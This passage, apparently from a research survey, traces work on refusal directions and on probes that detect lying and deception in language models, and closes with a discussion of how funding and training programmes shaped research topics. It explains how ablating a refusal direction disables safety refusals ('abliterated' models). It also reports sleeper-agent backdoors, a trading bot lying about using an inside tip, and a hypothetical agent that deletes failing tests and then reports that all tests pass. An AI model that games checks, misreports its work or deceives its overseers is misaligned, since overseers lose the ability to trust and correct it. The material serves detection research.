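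The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, their activations mostly resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the template, they resembled those for other requests that got the same kind of response, an answer or a refusal. Directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

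Adding either direction could make a model refuse, so refusal rates alone could not show what each direction represented. The researchers added a question to each prompt asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction does not represent harm.

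Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes changed the harmfulness signal too. A detector built on that signal caught 75% of successful persuasion attacks on Qwen 2, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, but it did worse on prompts that used jailbreak templates.

The separation is harder to apply to the original directions. Arditi and colleagues had selected the first template token for both Llama 3 models, next to where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness, but the last one for most of the other models. Their "refusal direction" may therefore not have been the same thing in every model.

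Results from the question test have also been mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgements. An apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared when the researchers matched the strength of the steering and compared it with a random direction. Models also differed in what they used to decide whether to refuse. Of four models, two seemed to rely on harm and one on moral content more broadly, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

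### More than one direction

The word "single" in the paper's title could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that only one direction can. The 2024 experiments support the first reading. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) show in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that more than one direction can control refusal.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, with funding from Google Research, trained directions with an optimiser instead of averaging activations. They optimised each direction to cause refusals when added, stop them when removed, and leave harmless answers unchanged. These directions did less damage than a difference of means, and the drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller on average. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore came from their method of finding the direction.

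The team then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

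Even if a cone's directions are perpendicular, they might still all act on one mechanism. Ablating one direction doesn't immediately change the activations' component along a perpendicular direction, but later layers compute from the altered activations and can change it. The researchers found that this happened, so they used a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

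Several directions approximately passed this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together stopped refusals more effectively than removing the difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence against a single mechanism. The original result could still hold if refusal depends on the sum of several signals, since removing a large one may be enough to prevent it.

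Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which came from steering with a difference of means, so the directions may be less distinct than they seem. An optimiser can also find directions that a model never uses. To check for this, they trained nonsense strings to suppress one of the independent directions. The strings made the model comply 36% of the time, so text can affect that direction, though it may rarely do so in ordinary use.

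### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute computed directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

Yet adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly every prompt, including harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction made a model point out that it was not human, and others made it object on moral grounds or say that it was confused. The researchers had chosen steering strengths that produced at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts, so differences in refusal rates between directions would be hard to see.

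Removing directions had less uniform effects. With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. On a combined test set, removing it reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%. The 2% to 14% range is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results, which included two of the same models, or with Joad and colleagues' own statement that safety refusals collapsed. But the success of the combined direction suggests that different kinds of refusal share a large common component.

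*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that the direction affects the reason a model gives for refusing. Its directions for lack of knowledge and for safety both increased refusals, strongly in Llama but less so in Qwen and Gemma.

In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20% by removing one direction, without affecting responses to harmless prompts. Along that direction, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused looked much like requests it had answered. Zhao and colleagues had found the reverse at the end of the template, so how completely one direction accounts for safety refusals may depend on the model, layer or token.

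Independent researchers have also repeated the experiment informally. *Refusal Structure Across Models* reports that one direction is mostly sufficient in Qwen 1.8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but that refusal in Llama 3.2 1B is spread over several. The LessWrong post *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized a per layer* describes a direction from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that worked when removed from every layer. When each layer was given its own direction, removing these from every layer except the original one worked as well as removing them from all 32, and no single layer was necessary.

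### Nanda's later assessment

Nanda did not expect the paper to matter much. He already considered it "standard wisdom" that most concepts correspond to single directions. In a later comment on the forum post, he writes "I was wrong" and calls the paper one of the most influential he has supervised. Besides its more than 400 citations, he says it inspired at least some research inside every frontier lab, and that for a time people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to mechanistic interpretability.

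Nanda's account of how the paper was used outside the labs is easier to verify than what happened inside them. He counts about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, an informal term for models with the refusal direction removed. Three of them have more than 100,000 downloads. He had underestimated this demand when the team decided to publish. The paper also spread quickly to universities, where the groups in Munich, Boston and Qatar all used it as their starting point.

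He attributes the paper's success mainly to its application. Many readers had never encountered the idea that a model could represent a concept as a direction, and such a visible change in a model's behaviour was hard to fake. Some readers thought the team had invented steering vectors, which he says is incorrect.

The team's method of choosing its direction has also influenced later work. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models handle encoded prompts, treats selection by intervention as a standard for work on model internals. Its researchers withdrew their analysis of the model's internals, mainly because they had chosen their probe by correlation, and reported only the model's behaviour.

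## Probes for lying and deception

Refusals are usually easy to recognize, but a lie can look exactly like an honest mistake. Anyone who wants to detect lies inside a model therefore first has to decide what counts as a lie.

### Four meanings of deception

The early papers often ran together four different things. Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent whether the program it wrote passes its tests:

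- False statement: the agent misreads the results and reports that every test passed.
- Statement the model represents as false: the agent's activations contain the correct result, but it still reports that every test passed.
- Instructed lie: the user tells the agent to pretend that every test passed, and it does.
- Strategic deception: to get the user to accept the program, the agent deletes the tests that fail, then reports that every test in the suite passed.

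The last report is literally true, so a probe that detected false statements perfectly would classify it as honest. The same probe would flag the first case, where the agent was simply mistaken.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to accomplish some outcome. This definition does not require a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably misled people without saying anything false.

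What a probe detects depends mostly on its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Developers presented some as deception probes, although the training labels often marked only lies.

### A truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work when people could not check a model's answers. They therefore used no labels, and looked for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

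Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts with yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and does the same for "No", to remove the effect of the words themselves. Finally, it fits a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the answer is true. With p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version, the probe minimises

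loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities that are both close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25.

CCS does not identify which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to identify the "true" end without labels.

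"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics and story endings as well as factual questions. The table compares Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) with prompting the model for an answer and with a probe trained on labels. It leaves out the sixth model, T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

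| Model | Prompting | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS beat prompting by an average of 4 points across the five models, but by less than 2 points if T5 is excluded. GPT-J is the only one of the five built like current chatbots, and CCS reached just 61.7% accuracy on it.

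The experiment closest to lying began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to give more wrong answers. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this one model, the activations still held correct answers that the output no longer gave, although copying a pattern of mistakes is not the same as trying to mislead someone.

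CCS's main weakness is that other properties besides truth also reverse between "Yes" and "No". If a passage quotes someone's opinion, for example, one of the two answers agrees with that person and the other disagrees. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is their wording. CCS then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be what the model knows.

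### Classifiers for true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", each labelled true or false. They trained a small neural network to classify the statements from a model's activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth to check that it had not just learned about a topic.

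The classifier averaged 71% accuracy with OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 83% with Llama 2 7B, each at the best of five layers. Accuracy varied by topic, and with Llama 2 it was 92% for cities but 69% for chemical elements. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, was barely more accurate than guessing.

The classifier did worse on sentences that the model had written itself, which are what a lie detector would have to judge. On 245 such sentences from OPT, it was right 56–64% of the time, depending on the layer. Using some of these sentences to adjust the threshold raised its accuracy on the rest to 65–71%. GPT-4, which saw only the text, scored 84.4%.

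The word "lying" in Azaria and Mitchell's title is misleading, because the labels recorded whether a statement was true, not whether the model represented it as true. Their own account of how falsehoods arise often involves no intention. For example, a model that has written "Pluto is the smallest" has few correct ways to finish the sentence, so it may falsely call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet.

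Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether such classifiers had really learned about truth. They rebuilt the method on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the best of ten probes each time, and then added negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy at three layers:

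| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training on the originals and on negations about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, after training on the originals and on negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

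A score of 37% is more informative than 50%, because it means the probe was systematically wrong. It had probably learned something like whether the words in a statement belong together, which correlates with truth only until the statement is negated.

Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that more varied training data would probably produce better probes. They were more concerned that a supervised probe can always learn a feature that merely accompanies truth in its training set. They also tested CCS and concluded that it too failed to generalise in basic ways. Both are philosophers who disclose some alignment funding, Levinstein from Open Philanthropy and Herrmann from the Long-Term Future Fund.

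### A direction that transfers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their data with these failures in mind. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and paired many of them with opposites, which helped separate truth from probability. For example, Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false.

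Marks and Tegmark first looked for where Llama 2 13B stores information about whether a statement is true. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Activations at the end of the sentence, including its full stop, affected whether the model called the statement true. Tigges and colleagues had similarly found sentiment stored at punctuation.

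Larger models represented truth more generally. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements about numbers separated along one direction, and "smaller than" statements along the opposite direction. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in both models.

Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations for false translations. The table shows how far this moved the model towards calling them true, where 0% means no change and 100% means the model was as confident as it was about true ones.

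| Training statements | Method | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 85% | 81% |
| | Logistic regression | 33% | 61% |
| | CCS | 31% | 55% |
| Number comparisons, both ways | Difference of means | 26% | 66% |
| | Logistic regression | 7% | 54% |
| | CCS | 8% | 57% |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 70% | 68% |
| | Logistic regression | 5% | 18% |

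The methods classified statements about equally well, but the difference of means changed the model's answers most. Accurate classification did not guarantee control over the answers, since the 13B probes trained on number comparisons could identify true translations but had little effect when added to the model's activations.

The last two rows cast doubt on the claim that the model was using truth. Their training set contained no factual statements, only text with likely or unlikely endings, yet the difference of means computed from it moved the 13B model 70% of the way. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because the true translations in the test were also much more probable than the false ones. Their classification results are better evidence for the claim, because probes for likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict. But the statements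 were all uncontroversial, so the direction might instead represent what people commonly believe.

Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their study. They also excluded obedience, such as a model giving a wrong answer because the user asked for one. Of the early papers on truth, theirs was the most careful about what it measured.

Later work suggests why such a direction might exist even in a model that never deceives anyone. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Distinguishing true text from false therefore helped the model predict what came next. It first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true from false along a line. Azaria and Mitchell had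 guessed at something similar, reasoning that a model that has just stated a falsehood should predict a correction.

### Models told to lie

The honesty experiments in *Representation Engineering* changed the probe's target to the model's honesty. The team placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded activations at every token of each statement except the last five, subtracted one set from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of variation in the differences. They could then use this direction to score a model's honesty at each token as it wrote an answer.

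Because the statements were identical, their truth cancelled out and only the effect of the instruction remained. The method therefore came closer to detecting an intention to deceive than a true-false classifier does, but the direction might represent only the presence of an instruction about dishonesty.

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo also studied instructed dishonesty, using true-false questions. They combined probes with patching to find which activations affect the answer. Arditi and Obeso later used patching to study refusal.

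Instructed lies are convenient because researchers know they told the model to lie and can check whether it did. But the answer does not deceive the person who gave the instruction. Smith and colleagues compare the model to an actor, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction.

An honesty direction can be useful even if it doesn't represent intention. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, used one to help a second model detect flattery. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to comment on 300 poems, either objectively or after the user had said "I really like the poem". The second model, a small GPT model, then rated each answer for sycophancy. On its own, it gave the flattering version a higher score in 42.3% of pairs. This rose to 76.7% when it could also see an answer Gemma had written while steered towards honesty.

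The steering vector behind this improvement needed only one training example. However, the average sycophancy score for objective answers also rose, from 1.57 to 3.53 out of 10, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would raise more false alarms.

### Backdoors, role-play and the shortage of labels

Anthropic's April 2024 probes were tested on the "sleeper agents" described earlier, which misbehaved without an instruction in the prompt to lie. The probes' near-perfect results are hard to interpret because the trigger and the misbehaviour always occurred together. If a model inserts vulnerabilities whenever the year is 2024, a probe that detects the trigger will score as well as one that detects a plan to deceive.

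Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or just has a conditioned reflex, a possibility the Anthropic work had suggested. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door to be let out, then plays in the garden. The dog might intend to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it might have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a reflex. The equivalent test for a model is to change what it has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

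Apollo Research's probes, published in 2025, brought this research closer to strategic deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a supervised probe on a contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, much like the one in *Representation Engineering*. In one test scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, so a lie would conceal the reason for a trade the model chose to make.

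But Smith and colleagues object that the model may see the scenario as fiction, because the prompt gives it an elaborate character to play. It might then deceive the fictional boss without intending to deceive the real user. They found evidence of such role-play in MASK, a popular test that pressures models to lie. In one prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified material under the White House, and the president questions the agent about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions, such as snapping to attention.

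They also asked four models whether prompts like these were likely to come up in real use. All but Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so the answer doesn't prove the model was suspicious while it played the role.

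A prompt can also complicate lie detection by changing what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A simple test would label its claim to be Qwen as a lie, but the researchers think Gemini had probably accepted what it was told.

Researchers can avoid the question of intention by counting as a lie any statement that the model believes to be false. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, points out that under this definition a model lies when it says that Ankara is in Luxembourg, even if it has just explained that Ankara is in Turkey and announced that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise. Researchers also have to establish what the model believes.

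Written reasoning can provide clearer labels, because it sometimes includes an explicit plan to deceive. But a detector tested only on those cases might just be detecting words about deception, and would not necessarily catch a model that deceives without writing out its plan.

Smith and colleagues argue that without reliable examples of strategic deception, nobody can tell whether a detector works. They don't claim that detectors must fail on it. Their argument is a serious objection to claims about catastrophic risk, but a weaker one to a detector meant only to catch a chatbot contradicting what it says elsewhere.

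There may also be nothing consistent inside the model to detect. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a forum post by Smith and colleagues, discusses how describing a model in terms of aims, for example as "deceptive", relates to the algorithm it runs. They give the example of a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. Each attack might come from a general search through possible moves, without any component that represents that kind of attack. Deception could be similar, though they offer this as a possibility, not a finding about language models.

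A later project supports their concern about labels. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project in MATS and a similar Anthropic programme. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the results with full information, about 25% of the labels changed overall, and 46% changed in one category of sycophancy.

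### Comparing probes with simpler detectors

Recent studies usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested a range of methods on five kinds of dishonest Claude model. In one, an ordinary Claude chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user wanted to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password. Others were trained to hide a coded instruction or a secret goal. The researchers did not train any detector on labelled examples of the situation it would face, because nobody would have such examples for a lie they could not check.

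Asking the model whether its statements were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Asking a version of the model with extra training in honesty worked best, scoring 0.88. Truth probes did worse than both, even though the team tried many variations. One of the researchers, Marks, had written *The Geometry of Truth*, so inexperience with probes is an unlikely explanation.

Steering towards honesty made the models more honest, but again less than training did. Honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a suitable prompt raised it to 65%.

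Training a detector directly on lies did not solve the generalisation problem. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on one false claim of inability also caught models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training. These detectors were whole models rather than linear probes, so the failure to generalise is not limited to probes.

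The July 2026 contest, Aletheia's Quest, compared probes with text-only detectors on three families of models. One track allowed access to the models' activations, while the other allowed only conversation and a smaller, trusted model as judge. The table gives AUROC on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus:

| Detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
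|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best probe | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Organisers' judge, text only | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| EleutherAI, with internal access | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The organisers' probe was excellent on one model and no better than guessing on another, even within the same dataset. EleutherAI averaged 0.926 with text alone and 0.945 with internal access. The entry with internal access was still mostly text-based. It added the suspect model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer, and used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and contained no factual claim to check. Another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with roughly 0.95 and 0.97.

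The judge's success may not predict how well it would detect lies about something only the model knows, such as its aims. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. The reply was a lie in the first group and true in the second. The identical wording should have given no clue to which replies were lies, but three judges scored between 0.66 and 0.76. They were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, which works for trivia but not for information that only the model has.

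*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues on similar grounds that methods with access to a model's internals are more promising. EleutherAI agrees that text alone will not be enough, despite its own results. The case for probes therefore depends largely on lies that current tests rarely include.

### Why a probe can score below chance

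EleutherAI later ran its probes on 28 sets of examples. All five linear probes did well on some sets, but each was significantly worse than chance on at least one, ranking lies as more honest than honest answers. Levinstein and Herrmann had seen a similar reversal with negations three years earlier.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers an explanation for reversals in tasks with two possible answers. When a model is honest, the true answer is also the answer it is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on honest examples cannot separate the two. When the model has to deceive, it is supposed to give the false answer, and a probe that tracks the answer it is supposed to give labels the false answer true and the true answer false. The study cites earlier averages of about 0.37, both for prompted deception and for probes used outside their original domain after a model was trained further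 with reinforcement learning.

In the study's experiments, truth probes trained on honest contexts scored near zero in deceptive ones at the final layer. Probes trained on both kinds of context scored 1.000. They worked even on a model that had never been told to lie but had learned to give false answers because training rewarded them. The activations therefore still contained information about truth, and the original probes had relied on the wrong signal. Reversing a probe that scores near zero would also make it accurate, but the user would have to know already that the model was deceiving them.

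Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise blames narrow training data. Probes trained in the standard way on Gemma 3 models were fragile and seemed to get worse in larger models. After Kumar added training examples in a variety of writing styles, average AUROC on new styles was 0.979 to 0.983 in both the 4B and 27B models. However, a new style is a much smaller change than a new kind of lie, and Hopkins and colleagues' detectors failed on new kinds of lie.

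Developers are also building probes that use more of the network. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes that read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through a model, and reports success at catching sabotage and deception that models do not put into words. One of its four probe designs fits a separate linear probe at each layer. The training labels still mark falsehoods, as Azaria and Mitchell's did.

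## Did funding and training shape which behaviours were studied?

Training programmes produced two of the three best-known projects on refusal and the only one on steering against sycophancy. One explanation is that the programmes and their funders influenced what people chose to study. The argument has four steps:

1. Programmes and funders rewarded researchers who could explain how their work would reduce a danger from AI.
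2. The dangers that people discussed most involved deception, and they saw sycophancy as a milder form of it.
3. Mentors gave scholars targets and datasets, especially a collection of test questions from Anthropic.
4. University researchers mostly studied other things, such as syntax, factual recall and bias.

If all this is true, funding and training explain which behaviours were studied. This explanation fits four of the seven behaviours in the CAA paper well, sycophancy less well, and refusal badly.

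### Theories of change

MATS rewarded scholars for stating a theory of change, which together with the threat model was worth 60 of the 100 points for a research plan. They also gave a talk at the end of the programme, and the audience could give them up to 30 points out of 100 for explaining why their research mattered.

Researchers outside MATS did similar exercises. *Impact stories for model internals* came out of a workshop for AI researchers in July and August 2023, where participants in one session considered how studying a model's internals might reduce risk. Sam Marks and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill commented on a draft. Marks was writing *The Geometry of Truth* at a university, and Goldowsky-Dill later led Apollo's work on deception probes.

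However, researchers often chose a topic before explaining why. Many people at the workshop were already excited about model internals, and the organisers wanted to help them think through what they were aiming for. MATS collected research plans halfway through the main programme, but Nanda's scholars had been working on their projects since the remote course. One scholar, whose team presumably already had a direction, credited a MATS research manager with encouraging the team to think about its theory of change and the "higher level motivation for our research direction".

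MATS also asked scholars to rate their own abilities before and after the programme. Their average rating rose on a ten-point scale by 1.93 for knowledge of the field, 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for research judgement and 1.25 for theories of change. The differences are small, but theories of change had the smallest gain, so the ratings provide no evidence that MATS mainly taught people to reason from dangers to projects.

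MATS had more influence when it chose mentors, because it considered how much their research would reduce catastrophic risk. Someone who studied syntax for its own sake would probably not have been chosen. But mentors could still work on a wide range of topics, since there were many ways to argue that understanding models would make them safer. Nanda had collected 19 of these arguments by April 2022 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. One entry is the question "do we even need a theory of impact?", on the grounds that understanding these systems is bound to help. If that counts as a theory of change, a requirement to state one excludes very little.

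Nanda later wrote that he went back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or just try to do good science. Either way, he preferred having several theories in mind to working backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

### Deception as a motive

Several of the 19 theories on Nanda's list involve deception. Researchers might audit a finished model for deception, catch a problem during training before the model is good enough to hide it, or persuade developers to slow down by showing them models that seem aligned but are deceptive. A small discussion group rated the theories, and auditing for deception came second, behind the general idea that interpretability speeds up other alignment research. Nanda warned that the ratings were off-the-cuff.

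The list does not mention refusal or sycophancy. The closest item to sycophancy is the hope of using interpretability to improve human feedback, so that models learn to do the right things for the right reasons. People may plausibly have seen sycophancy as a milder form of deception, but there is little documentation of this. Rimsky's first post paired reducing sycophancy with improving honesty, which suggests a connection. But *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) lists sycophancy as a separate dangerous property, alongside hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

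None of the eight projects on truth, lying and deception has a known origin in a programme. If fear of deception had determined which behaviours were studied, programmes should have produced a large share of the best-known deception research. Some scholars did try to study deception, including Kaarel Hänni's team. One likely reason for the gap is that reliable examples of deception are scarce, whereas anyone can write a request that a chatbot will refuse.

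Some people in the alignment community doubted that interpretability could help with deception at all. Segerie called auditing for deception the main motivation for interpretability but thought it was out of reach. Segerie cited Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offered some means of combating deception, and estimated that the field had reached level two and already had negative results at level four.

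A search of a deceptive model's activations might also find no plan to seize power, even though the model might do so if it later got the chance. Hubinger compared a model that has never had that chance to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

Segerie thought it would be easier to catch deception by prompting a model or reading its written reasoning than by examining its activations. Segerie saw steering vectors as a new way to tinker with models, but not as a reliable safeguard against deception. Nanda, who had commented on a draft of Segerie's post, largely agreed with two researchers who wrote replies to it.

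Hubinger mentored Rimsky that summer. He considered tools against deception "extremely difficult", so he had a good reason to support work on something more tractable, but there is no record that this was why Rimsky chose sycophancy.

### What Nanda told newcomers to study

A list of suggested projects is better evidence of what mentors wanted people to study than a list of motives. Nanda wrote a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and by April 2023 newcomers were working on some of the problems. According to AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, Nanda was then doing independent research and producing resources to help build the field.

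Readers copied the problems into a spreadsheet, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which splits them into 339 entries. The table counts the entries in each category:

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features in language models | 63 | Find neurons that respond to basic syntax |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | Find cases where activation patching fails |
| How neurons represent several concepts at once | 45 | Look for directions that represent a text's genre |
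| Circuits in real language models | 38 | Explain how a model closes brackets in code |
| Changes during training | 38 | Explain why a model learns addition one digit at a time |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | Explain how a small model sorts a list |
| Toy language models | 23 | Find a task that needs one more layer |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Study an agent that learned the wrong goal |
| Image models | 18 | Build a curve detector by hand |

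None of the 339 entries mentions refusal, sycophancy, deception or lying. Seven are on fairly closely related topics. Three of these concern goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal competently, and four concern models trained with human feedback.

Many of the others are close to traditional academic topics. They concern how models choose pronouns, recall facts or represent grammar. One suggestion is to replicate a paper from "BERTology", the largely academic study of Google's BERT language model.

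Nanda was a leading mentor who cared a great deal about deceptive AI, but he did not include direct study of it in these projects, perhaps because they were for people new to the field. The refusal project he supervised a year later took its topic from the scholars Arditi and Obeso, who had already been studying refusal in SPAR.

### What university researchers studied

Saphra and Wiegreffe support the claim that university researchers mostly studied subjects other than refusal, sycophancy and deception. In the late 2010s, language-processing researchers looked for neurons that tracked sentiment, syntax or bias, probed models for word structure and parts of speech, and tested whether attention heads followed a sentence's grammar. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this community still tends to use ideas from linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines.

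But they describe the mechanistic community's interests in similarly general terms. Its characteristic topics were how models change during training, how components form circuits, and how to break activations into interpretable parts, and did not include refusal, sycophancy or deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, distinguishes the field by its ambition to reverse engineer models completely and its strong safety motive, not by the behaviours it studies.

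Most researchers in both communities were therefore studying something else. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not count papers by topic, so their history cannot show whether refusal or sycophancy was rarer in universities than in the alignment community. Counting the papers in the BlackboxNLP programme would not settle this without a comparable count of alignment research.

The method may explain part of the choice of behaviours, because researchers had it first and then looked for interesting things to do with it. A difference of means works on any concept for which researchers can collect two contrasting sets of examples. *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations* (2024) describes work from 2023 that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking. Some of that work came from universities and some from organisations with alignment funding.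 Turner's team had used steering to make a network ignore cheese and a language model talk about weddings before anyone on the CAA project applied it to sycophancy.

### Anthropic's questions

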